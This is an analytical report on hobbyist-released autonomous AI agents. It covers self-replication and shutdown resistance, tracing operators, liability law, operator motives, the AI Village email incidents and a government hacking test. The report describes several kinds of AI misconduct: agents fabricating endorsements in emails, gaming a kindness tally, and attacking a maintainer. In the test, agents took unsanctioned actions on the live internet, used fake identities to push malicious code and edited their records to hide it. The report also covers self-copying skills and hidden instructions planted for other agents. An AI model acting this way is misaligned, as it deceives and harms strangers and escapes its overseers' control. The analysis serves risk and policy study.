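No agent described here would pass the test of being impossible to shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker test, that shutdown by any single party has become difficult in practice. The paper describes four stages of progress towards this. At first, a sponsor pays for everything, and anyone who cancels the agent's credentials ends it. Next, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or account. Then it can set up copies elsewhere, so losing one machine no longer ends it. Finally, it can also change its methods when platforms change their defences.

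For the copying stage, they say that new copies must appear faster than others disappear. In the invented example from Automaton, a successful agent earned $1 a day after costs and needed $60 to fund a copy, so it could make one every 60 days. If hosts removed each copy after 50 days on average, the number of agents would fall even if every copy succeeded. But if each agent earned $20 a day, it could fund a copy every three days, and hosts would have to be much faster. Slow, clumsy enforcement is therefore enough only while agents earn little. This assumes that copies are removed one at a time. If they all use the same model provider, that provider can stop them all at once.

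Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Automaton was built for the middle stages but has not yet been shown to reach them. Spore.fun, a 2024 project, may have come closest to self-replication. Hu and Fangting write that its agents hold wallets and accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and breed successors, some of which survive while others die out. But the project exists to let agents breed, so its agents haven't had to evade a host trying to remove them. Qu and colleagues add that most such agents depend on memecoins for income, which leaves them vulnerable whenever a platform changes its rules.

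They also argue that companies and governments can make persistent agents rarer but can't rule them out. That is probably right, though making them rarer still helps a good deal if each agent can do only modest harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic about organisations that lose track of their own agents. If copies keep running after an organisation believes it has switched them off, their actions can still be attributed to it, and no party can shut down the whole population.

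### Finding the person behind an agent

People can switch off an agent without knowing whose it is, but they need to know that to hold anyone responsible for it. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous. The Shamblog mentions clues to the operator's location and background, which Shambaugh kept to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. A less considerate victim could have published them, and might have identified the wrong person.

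Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to send him a code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the agent without revealing who they were, so a court would still have no one to summon. Moltbook's check, which linked each agent to an X account, had the same limitation.

In The Shamblog, Shambaugh goes further and calls for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. He argues that the laboratories' safety filters won't help against open models running on people's own computers.

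Some identifiers for agents already exist, but they mostly identify programs. Allen and colleagues describe Agent Cards, files that list what an agent can do and where it comes from, and ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for public registries of agents and their reputations. A permanent public record makes it hard to rewrite an agent's history, but it doesn't prevent the agent's owner from lying at the start. Allen and colleagues point out that the usual remedy is to appoint a trusted authority, which designers of such networks hoped to avoid.

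Hu and Fangting explored what might happen if a registry did require a human owner. They wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that required every agent to have an owner and an heir, then had language models play its defenders and attackers. The attackers bribed officials to declare living owners dead and inherited their agents. The defenders added more witnesses, waiting periods and biometric checks, and each addition made a convincing false identity more valuable. In the last round, an agent hired people to take the biometric checks for it, set up a fake owner, and became its own owner through inheritance.

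A game like this illustrates the main objection to compulsory registration, though it isn't a forecast. Honest people would have to go through every check, while the operators most worth finding would have the strongest reason to cheat. A registry would also be a tempting target. Moltbook could replace the access keys it had exposed, but nobody could replace owners' names leaked from a registry. Such a leak could expose someone whose lawful agent posts about their illness or criticises their government.

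Cryptography could reduce the privacy problem. Allen and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove it is on an approved list without revealing which entry is its own. A registrar could then keep the owners' names and release one only under a court order, though people would still have to trust the registrar. Requiring fewer owners to register would also help. The woman who had an agent email her sister about a picnic shouldn't need to register it, but a site like GitHub has a better case for knowing who is responsible for an account that contacts strangers all day.

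### When nobody ordered the harm

Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* explains that an agent has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it in its own name. A representative of the software company Edge & Node told DeFi Rate that whoever deploys an agent "owns the outcome". That is a good rule of thumb, but an injured person usually has to show that the operator did something wrong.

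The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) summarises the state's existing negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. A court would consider what a reasonably careful operator would have done, such as reading an agent's posts about named people before they were published. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that defendants will argue they could not reasonably have foreseen what the agent did.

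California's Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code from 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section makes no exception for hobbyists or for free software.

The section doesn't make operators automatically liable, however. It expressly lets them dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Operators can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have expected what it did. That argument gets weaker with every widely reported case. An operator whose agent attacks a maintainer after February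 2026 will have trouble claiming that the attack was unforeseeable.

Messages telling an agent not to ask, like those MJ Rathbun's operator sent, would also help an injured person prove carelessness. The operator could have switched MJ Rathbun off, although the agent argued against blaming operators in a comment that The Shamblog reproduces, asking what they could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

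Defamation law is harder to apply to an agent. In American law, the claim generally requires a false statement of fact, made to other people, that damages someone's reputation. The person suing must also show fault. For a private person, that normally means showing the defendant was at least careless about the truth, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Calling a maintainer insecure is probably an opinion, which the law protects, but inventing facts about him might be defamatory.

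An operator who never read the post couldn't have known it was false. A private person could argue that it was careless to let a language model publish accusations unread, since such models are well known for producing false statements. A public figure would have a much harder case to make. The operator's position gets worse if they learn about the post and leave it online. Judges developed these rules for human writers, and how they will apply the rules to an unattended agent is uncertain.

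American hacking law leaves a similar gap. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when its agent breaks into a system without direct human instruction. They are writing about the laboratories, but an enthusiast whose agent did the same would face the same uncertainty.

People who write agent software but don't run anyone's agent are in a different position. Allen and colleagues discuss the American prosecution over Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide who had paid whom. By their account, the argument is based on keeping the service running, not on writing its code. If courts extended that reasoning to agents, Sigil Wen would face more legal risk for selling servers to automatons than for publishing the program. The Tornado Cash case concerns financial regulation, though, so this is only an analogy.

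Qu and colleagues consider giving an agent a limited legal identity, so that courts could fine it and require it to carry insurance. They recognize that operators could use this identity to avoid liability, so they propose letting authorities seize the agent's money while still holding liable the people who enabled or profited from it.

### Europe's new product rules

In Europe, an injured person will soon have another way to claim compensation, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable when defective products, including software, cause certain kinds of harm. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. When deciding whether a product is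 defective, the court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, which could matter for an agent that edits its own personality file.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the Union corrected in May. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that the national drafts already differed, for instance on non-financial losses. All the releases described so far happened too early to fall under the new rules.

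Most enthusiasts would escape the rules of the EU Product Liability Directive. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It also exempts manufacturers who never put a product on the market or into service, which it defines as commercial acts. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in return for personal data can sometimes count as commercial, even if no money is charged.

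Suppose that in 2027 a company sells a household assistant, and a defect in it wipes a family's photographs. The family can claim against the company, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for work. If the family had downloaded a similar program from volunteers who gave it away, they would have no claim against the volunteers under the directive. But the model behind the free program may come from a company, and under the directive's preamble, providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. To claim against that company, the family would have to show that the model itself was defective, not just the volunteers' program.

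The exclusion is sensible, because few volunteers would publish software if they were liable for what every stranger did with it. But it leaves a gap when somebody gives free software a reckless personality file and releases it. National negligence law still applies to that person, since the directive doesn't affect such claims. Even without the exclusion, the directive wouldn't help someone in Shambaugh's position much, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data, but not damage to a reputation.

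### What changed in practice

Most changes that companies and projects made in 2026 were to default settings, such as the cautious line in OpenClaw's standard personality file and Anthropic's automatic check of commands. These help inattentive operators, who may be the majority, but a determined operator can delete the line or turn off the check.

Code-hosting sites can close an agent's account, and the operator can't undo that. MJ Rathbun's GitHub account went quiet, but The Shamblog doesn't establish whether the operator or GitHub was responsible. Matplotlib already had its rule about human contributors, and enforcing it triggered the agent's reaction.

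As of October 2026, no court or regulator appears to have penalised any of the operators described here for something an agent did. ChaosGPT's operator, who had set out to destroy humanity, lost a Twitter account. Shaw Walters came closest to a penalty when he settled the class action over ai16z, but that case was about the marketing of a token.

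## What the operators wanted and where they stopped

No court or regulator appears to have penalised any of these operators, so the limits on their agents came mostly from the operators themselves. The table compares the best-documented cases in chronological order. It includes the AI Village, a group of agents that the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025.

| Agent | Handed over | Limit kept | Warning | What the operator did next | Named? |
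|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | A destructive goal, a Twitter account, no approval step | None known, though no money appears | Auto-GPT's notice on the screen | Carried on | No |
| Truth Terminal | An X account and a wallet | Ayrey filtered and selected posts | Its first messages, about deletion and other computers | Put it on X | Yes |
| Tee-Hee-He | Sole control of an X account and a wallet | Account logins returned after seven days | A stranger's memecoin within 90 minutes | Denied any connection with the coin | Yes, as two organisations |
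| AI Village | Computers, email accounts, open-ended goals | Fixed hours and public logs | False claims in emails to charities | Left email on for weeks, then restricted it after complaints | Yes |
| MJ Rathbun | A GitHub account, a blog, an open-ended job | A sandboxed machine and separate accounts | The agent's report of a bad reaction | Told it to be more professional and left it running | No |
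| Automaton | A wallet, its own code, the means to copy itself | A stop at zero balance, and written laws | Buterin's objections | Defended building such agents in public | Yes |
| Lobstar Wilde | $50,000, an X account, trading services | Several weeks without money or public contact | A crash that lost part of its memory | Restarted it with the wallet connected | Yes |

Ayrey's filter is the only limit in the table that had a person screen what an agent made public. The sandbox around MJ Rathbun protected only its operator, and Pash's limits on Lobstar Wilde lasted a few weeks. No operator is reported to have switched off their agent in response to a warning. But the warnings varied a lot, and a memecoin that strangers create is weak evidence of whether an agent is dangerous.

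### What they said and what they got

Operators often say they were curious, which is hard to check. In the account that The Shamblog reproduces, MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment, but no tally of the agent's accepted and rejected code is known. The only evidence for this motive is an anonymous statement made after the attack, when the operator had reason to prefer that explanation to an admission of inattention.

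Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, is easier to believe. In an interview that Mint carried in early 2026, he said he had built it as his "personal playground" and that it "was not intended for your mom". He had sold a software company for over $100 million in 2021 and gave OpenClaw away, so he hardly needed it to make money, although a job at OpenAI followed. In his security document, he warns users in bold type that no setup is perfectly secure. However, he released a tool and left other people to decide what to do with it.

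Humour and art are the most likely motives for ChaosGPT, but this is a guess from the tone of the video, because its operator never explained anything. Ayrey said he found Truth Terminal funny, and he also got a wallet worth millions on paper. Steinberger described Moltbook as performance art. An operator who wants laughs has a reason to loosen an agent's limits, because a dull agent won't attract an audience. Pash admitted this when he complained that harmless was boring.

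People who announced that their agent would earn money mostly did worse than people who were joking. The agents of dutchaiagency and Kevin Xu reportedly made no money, while Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde attracted a lot of it. The exceptions are the token sellers of 2024 and 2025, whose insiders could profit whether or not the agent did anything. An operator's denial of a profit motive is therefore weak evidence about what they stood to gain.

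Some operators say they believe that AIs should be independent, but saying so is weak evidence of commitment. The developers of Tee-Hee-He acted on the belief by giving up the password to the account, though only for a week. Sigil Wen says he maxed out his credit cards on Automaton. His service also sells computing time to the agents he wants to make sovereign, so he has a commercial reason as well as a principled one to promote their independence. He may be sincere, but we can't tell from his behaviour which reason matters more to him.

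The value of a public demonstration depends largely on how much of it outsiders can check. Tee-Hee-He's developers published their code and its fingerprint, and Sage publishes its agents' transcripts, but Wen hasn't published his agents' earnings. Demonstrators also benefit from the attention. Sage, for example, is a charity that asks for donations, and an agent that does something memorable is good publicity for it.

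These motives mix and change over time. Ayrey started with a joke, later developed a theory of AI safety, and then set up a foundation and a laboratory. People do find better reasons for things they already enjoy, so the shift doesn't prove he was dishonest. But each new reason also gave him more to lose by stopping.

An operator's stated motive is also a poor predictor of harm. ChaosGPT hurt nobody, although its operator told it to destroy humanity, while the agents in the AI Village upset several people after their operators told them to be kind.

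### Asking the owners

Operators gave most of these explanations in public, some of them during a scandal. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) asked less famous operators about their motives in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents in July and August 2026 and surveyed 53 owners around the end of that period.

Every interviewee described some wish to explore. One joined thinking, "Let's see what it wants when I'm not involved". Another wanted his agent "to become independent". A third gave his agent theology, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology, and said "it doesn't serve me".

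Others had more ordinary aims. One man used his agent to promote his professional platform and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying", so long as its posts earned points and nobody flagged them as spam. Another wanted new angles for his investments. A man who had considered using his agent as a "brand ambassador" valued consistency most, because he didn't want unpleasant surprises.

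The survey asked owners to choose up to two reasons for keeping their agents on Moltbook. Lai and colleagues report the answers for two subgroups, which together had 53 owners. Of these, 28 (53%) chose experimenting, learning or research, and 22 (42%) chose interacting with a community. About two thirds changed their agent's setup at least once a week. By their own account, these owners were fairly attentive, and few seem to have abandoned their agents.

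But the study examined what makes agents original rather than dangerous, and its sample would tend to leave out neglectful owners. The study covered only agents that had posted regularly, and the survey was limited to owners whose agents' posts were more distinctive than average. The researchers contacted 285 owners for the survey, and 18.6% gave usable answers. Owners who ignore their agents for months would probably ignore a researcher's message too. All 11 interviewees were men, and eight worked in technology.

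*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied what OpenClaw users wrote without being asked. The researchers collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 and used a language model to find the first-person accounts. This left 73,093 posts, each labelled with what the user valued, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the user got what they wanted.

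Users were usually satisfied with the agent's work but dissatisfied with having to supervise it. The agent met the user's expectations in 67.7% of posts about how well it did a task, but in only 34.7% of posts about the money or other resources it used and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. The risk figure is less dramatic than it looks, because people rarely post about being exposed to a risk unless they are unhappy about it.

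Users' values came up disproportionately often when they discussed the conditions they set before a job began, such as what the agent could reach, what it could spend and when it had to ask. So many ordinary users do think about limits, although the limits they discuss seem mostly meant to protect their own money and files. The figures count posts, not people, and one user who has had trouble can write dozens. Ma and colleagues also checked the model's labels on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories, so its error rate on the rest may be higher.

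### The AI Village and Rob Pike

Sage's experiment is useful because its staff are named and anyone can read what the agents did. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own computer, an internet connection and a Google account with email, and all of them share a group chat. The agents work four hours every weekday on a goal set by the staff, who otherwise send one to four messages a week. By mid-2026, more than 15 agents were running at a cost of roughly $10,000 a month.

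The goals are deliberately open-ended. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that ordinary tests can't show what an agent does when given a computer and an instruction like "raise money for charity". Sage set 16 goals between April and December 2025. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a park, and recruited 39 participants for an experiment with no control condition. Viewers could watch live and read each agent's chat messages, reasoning and memory.

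Trouble with email began in October, when Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a page on Sage's website, they emailed more than 50 charities about it, and none had replied by the end of the goal. But Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Heifer International sent two rejections. In their emails, the agents gradually recast these as an endorsement, and one email claimed that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally".

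The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and most contained false claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anybody. Sage published this in November in a fairly amused tone and didn't yet stop the agents from emailing strangers.

On 22 December Adam Binksmith, who helped create the Village, gave the agents a new goal for the holidays. His message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), asked for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, but the agents mostly counted emails sent. By Christmas Day they had tallied 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business, so the score under the rule in Binksmith's message was about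 one. These figures come from a summary by a Claude model, and the page carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

The evidence for the most famous email is better. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs it from the data behind the Village's public replay page. Pike helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way to encode text in the world's writing systems. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found his email address. It had added ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which makes the site display the author's email address. Six minutes later it had sent him six paragraphs of gratitude. In the previous half hour, it had written to two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum.

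The email was openly from an AI and included a notice that the Village publishes its conversations. That openness may have been what offended Pike most. He posted the message on Bluesky with a good deal of swearing and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He objected that an industry he accused of wrecking the planet and society had sent a machine to thank him for making software simpler.

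Two other programmers complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov told them that spamming people is not a kindness, and van Rossum replied only "Stop." The agents most likely found these complaints on 26 December, after they had emailed Pike. AI Digest dates the discovery to 18:10 on 25 December, half an hour before the email to Pike. But the log that Willison recovered shows the agent writing to van Rossum only at 18:28, and an agent discussing the complaints mentioned a new policy that Binksmith did not announce until 26 December.

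At 18:00 that day, Binksmith told the agents not to email anybody who hadn't contacted them first. They began preparing contributions to free software projects instead, and 37 minutes later he ruled out GitHub comments and pull requests as well. The agents then wrote a long guide to kindness that depends on consent.

Binksmith told Willison's readers that Sage "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", while the agents were working on the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but admitted that the reaction was more negative than his team would have predicted. Willison objected to letting agents contact strangers without a person reviewing the message. He didn't much mind the mistakes in the emails, since mistakes were bound to happen. The lack of review seems to be the better criticism, because Pike didn't want the email he received even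 though it was accurate and polite.

Sage eventually adopted roughly Willison's position. According to Binksmith, agents must now submit the recipient and content of any outreach to staff, who approve it only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still reply to people who write to them first. Sage had found that agents often overestimated how much strangers would value hearing from them, or didn't consider it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Sage moved from observer to approver for outreach only and could leave the rest of the experiment unchanged.

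The rule still depends on the model following its instructions. Willison pointed out that an agent with full use of a computer could open a free email account with another provider, so blocking its Google account wouldn't be enough. Sage's staff would probably see the message in the logs, but only after the agent had sent it.

Sage acted about a day after the Pike email, much faster than MJ Rathbun's operator. That comparison makes Sage look slightly better than it should, because its staff had known about the false emails to charities for at least a month. The public logs made it possible to establish within hours what had happened, but they didn't prevent it. No one was responsible for stopping the agent, even though anyone could have watched it type Pike's address.

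### How far they went

Operators who release an agent may accept a risk to themselves, accept a risk to strangers, continue after learning that the agent has caused harm, or want it to cause harm. The evidence for these gets weaker in that order.

People accept risks to themselves. Pash gave an agent $50,000, and OpenClaw users gave programs they didn't fully understand access to their private email. Nobody else has much reason to complain unless the email contains other people's secrets.

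Several operators also exposed strangers to risk. Pash's agent sent a man up a snowy peak, and MJ Rathbun's operator did not read its posts about named people before they went out. Some of these operators may not have considered the risks, let alone accepted them. Binksmith said his team hadn't "really grappled with" the agents' emails until December. That excuse is believable the first time, but it would be much less believable from anyone who releases a similar agent today.

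MJ Rathbun is the clearest case of an operator continuing after known harm. The operator may not have understood at first how serious the attack was, but the agent kept running for six days, by which time the story had been in the news. Sage is a less clear case. It knew in November that its agents had sent false claims to charities and let them keep emailing. This was careless rather than cruel, since the messages had probably taken each recipient only a few minutes to deal with.

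In no known case did an enthusiast both want serious harm and give an agent a realistic means of causing it. ChaosGPT's operator typed in a harmful goal but was probably joking. If MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh thought unlikely, they did want to hurt someone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found clearer malice on Moltbook, where people got round the site's checks on agents to run large spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other people's agents. Those people don't seem to be enthusiasts in the relevant sense, because hidden instructions only work if the victims don't know about them.

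### The operators nobody hears about

All of this comes from a few cases that became famous, mostly because something strange happened, so the known operators are a poor sample of all operators. Suppose 10,000 people release agents and 100 of them are reckless. If one in 20 reckless operators gets into the news, but only one in 10,000 careful ones, the public hears about five reckless operators and one careful one. Recklessness would look normal, even though 99% of operators were careful. These numbers are invented, but the real difference in newsworthiness could easily be that large.

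In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent that said it had $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its operator had given it a metered budget and rules against borrowing the operator's identity, forging documents or claiming to be human. Nobody has verified any of this, and the agent still bothered a stranger. But if the account is true, this operator set more limits than most of the famous ones, and almost nobody would have heard of the experiment if the agent had emailed someone without a blog.

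Most releases probably end because the owner gets bored. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 83.9% of owners' agents on Moltbook had been active in exactly one community, and most of the regular participants soon stopped. Owners who switch an agent off after a weekend, or whose agent keeps failing to log in, have little to report.

Researchers can't easily correct for this by looking at the owners' accounts. Li found that 30.9% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers, and that 31% of the agents in an early sample had names that looked mass-produced, including 167 called some version of "coalition_node". Those names are hard to reconcile with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding of one agent per account. The agents' activity doesn't settle who was in charge of them either. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) couldn't determine whether any particular agent acted alone, followed a person's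 directions or was simply a person posting. Lai and colleagues started with 181,585 agents and completed 11 interviews.

Publicity also depends on who gets hurt, so some harmful cases may be missing too. The outcry came over the email to Pike, who is famous and has a large audience, even though it contained no false claims and the October emails to charities did. A less prominent person might never find out an agent had written about them, or might assume the author was a person.

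The known cases therefore don't show what share of operators are reckless, and the surveys are too small and selective to show it either. The cases are much better evidence that certain kinds of operator exist, because one well-documented example is enough to establish that.

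## Whether one willing person is enough

People who worry about catastrophe from released agents don't need reckless operators to be common. Their argument works even if nearly everyone is careful, because it has only three premises:

1. Many people can run capable agents.
2. A few of them will give an agent dangerous freedom, out of malice, curiosity or carelessness.
3. One such release could do irreversible harm.

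If all three premises are true and stay true, irreversible harm becomes more likely the longer people keep releasing agents. The known cases support the first two fairly well. Tens of thousands of people probably had agents on Moltbook, and MJ Rathbun's operator left an agent running for six days after it attacked a stranger. But none of these agents did lasting damage on a serious scale, so the third premise needs other evidence.

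### The arithmetic

Suppose N people run agents, and each has a probability p of making a reckless release in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them makes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one reckless release that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and N is 200,000, the chance of at least one willing person is about 18%. If p is one in 10,000 and N is 10,000, it is about 63%. These inputs are illustrations, and nobody has measured p. When N × p is small, the chance is close to N × p, so an error in p changes the result by about the same factor. In the first example, lowering p to one in ten million reduces the chance from 18% to 2%. An 18% chance every year adds up to about 63% over five years.

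The Rathbun case allows a very rough guess at p for mild recklessness. If 50,000 people were running similar agents in February 2026, and only one kept an agent running after it had publicly attacked somebody, the rate would be one in 50,000. The true rate is probably higher, because most such attacks would never reach the news. Even at one in 50,000, a population of 200,000 operators would have a 98% chance of including at least one such person. So the second premise is close to certain for harm on the scale of an angry blog post.

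The chance of a catastrophe also depends on q, the probability that a reckless release ends in irreversible harm. Including q changes the formula to 1 − (1 − pq)^N.

| Reckless releases that end in irreversible harm | N = 200,000, p = one in a million | N = 10,000, p = one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 18% | 63% |
| One in 10 | 2% | 9.5% |
| One in 100 | 0.2% | 1% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

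Two people can agree about everything the operators did and still disagree about the risk by a factor of about 100, if one thinks q is one in ten and the other thinks it is one in 1,000. Most of the dispute is about q, and counting operators won't resolve it.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful release can happen without anyone being reckless, even if everyone involved wants the best for everybody. The problem arises when any one of several people can do something that affects them all, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm.

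Suppose the true value of releasing a certain agent is −1, so it would be better if nobody did it. Each person's estimate is right on average, but it includes a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A person whose error is greater than +1 will think the release is a good idea, and that happens about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one makes such an error is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. With 20 people, it is 97%.

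The most optimistic person decides for everyone, whatever the average opinion is. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth. A large enough crowd will include somebody who favours a terrible idea. If the idea's true value is −3, only about one person in 740 will mistakenly judge it to be good, but among 1,000 people there is a 74% chance that at least one will.

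Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's mistake resembles an enthusiast's because he released something that could spread without him and judged it by what the first few would do.

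The AI Village's kindness emails are a milder example, because one organisation's optimism was enough to put a message in Rob Pike's inbox.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the bias. They can compare their reasoning with others who face the same choice. They can also correct for the bias without talking to anybody, by working out what the action is probably worth if they are the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, the action's true value is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who is the only person facing the choice should then act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1.

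The model fits enthusiasts imperfectly. In the model, the people who held back had considered the action and judged it harmful. Most people who haven't released an agent have probably never thought about it, so their inaction is weaker evidence of harm. The model also leaves out fun, fame and money, which give an operator reasons to release an agent even when they expect it to do harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also objects in principle to *The Unilateralist's Curse*. It defends people who act without society's consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their rule against acting alone. That's a serious point, because such a rule would also have stopped many people who turned out to be right. But it is much stronger for actions that people can undo. If nine lone decisions in ten turn out well and the tenth does modest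 damage, society can recover, but the same record would be a disaster if the tenth were irreversible.

### What agents did in a government test

The best recent evidence on the third premise comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times across seven models. The agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

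Seventeen of these actions came from agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But the nine runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

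In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used free-software project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Five months earlier, MJ Rathbun had responded more crudely to a maintainer's refusal, by publishing an angry blog post.

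The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing firm disclosed such incidents on the same day, and that some attempts to hack outside systems had succeeded.

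### How a hobbyist's conditions differ

A hobbyist couldn't have reproduced this test exactly. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse for hacking, which it can do only because it is a trusted testing partner. It had also set the agents a hacking task, so they were already looking for ways to break in, whereas most enthusiasts ask their agents for money, jokes or good deeds. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and it has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

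Other conditions were closer to those an enthusiast creates. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Enthusiasts set near-impossible goals on purpose, such as Pash's $1 million target or Sage's goal of reducing global poverty. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't expected that to be necessary. MJ Rathbun's personality file didn't include that instruction either.

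Hobbyists are at their greatest disadvantage in supervision. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The team then stopped every run within an hour. An agent on a home computer has no security team watching its traffic, so noticing similar behaviour within three days would be a good result.

### Could an agent keep itself running?

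Harm is more likely to be irreversible if nobody can remove the agent that causes it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to new computers. On 11 simplified tasks, such as passing a customer identity check or buying computing time, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

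That is rapid progress, but the tests measure each skill separately, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed every task could complete the whole process. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and can't retry, it completes all four 13% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

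*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models told to copy themselves did so in a minority of runs, on undefended machines that the researchers had built for the purpose. This weakens the IC3 survey's earlier claim that copying onto outside computers remains out of reach, though an agent on the open internet would first have to find a suitable machine, and most machines have some defences.

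AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. This is less reassuring with enthusiasts, because an operator can tell a model to copy itself. Sigil Wen built self-copying into Automaton as a feature.

### How long until anyone can run such a model

Mythos 5 runs on computers that its provider controls, so an enthusiast acting without a provider's permission is limited to what open-weight models can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many ability tests.

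The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October, of six to seven months. If a comparable open-weight model follows four to seven months after AISI's July test, it would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. That is a simple projection, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

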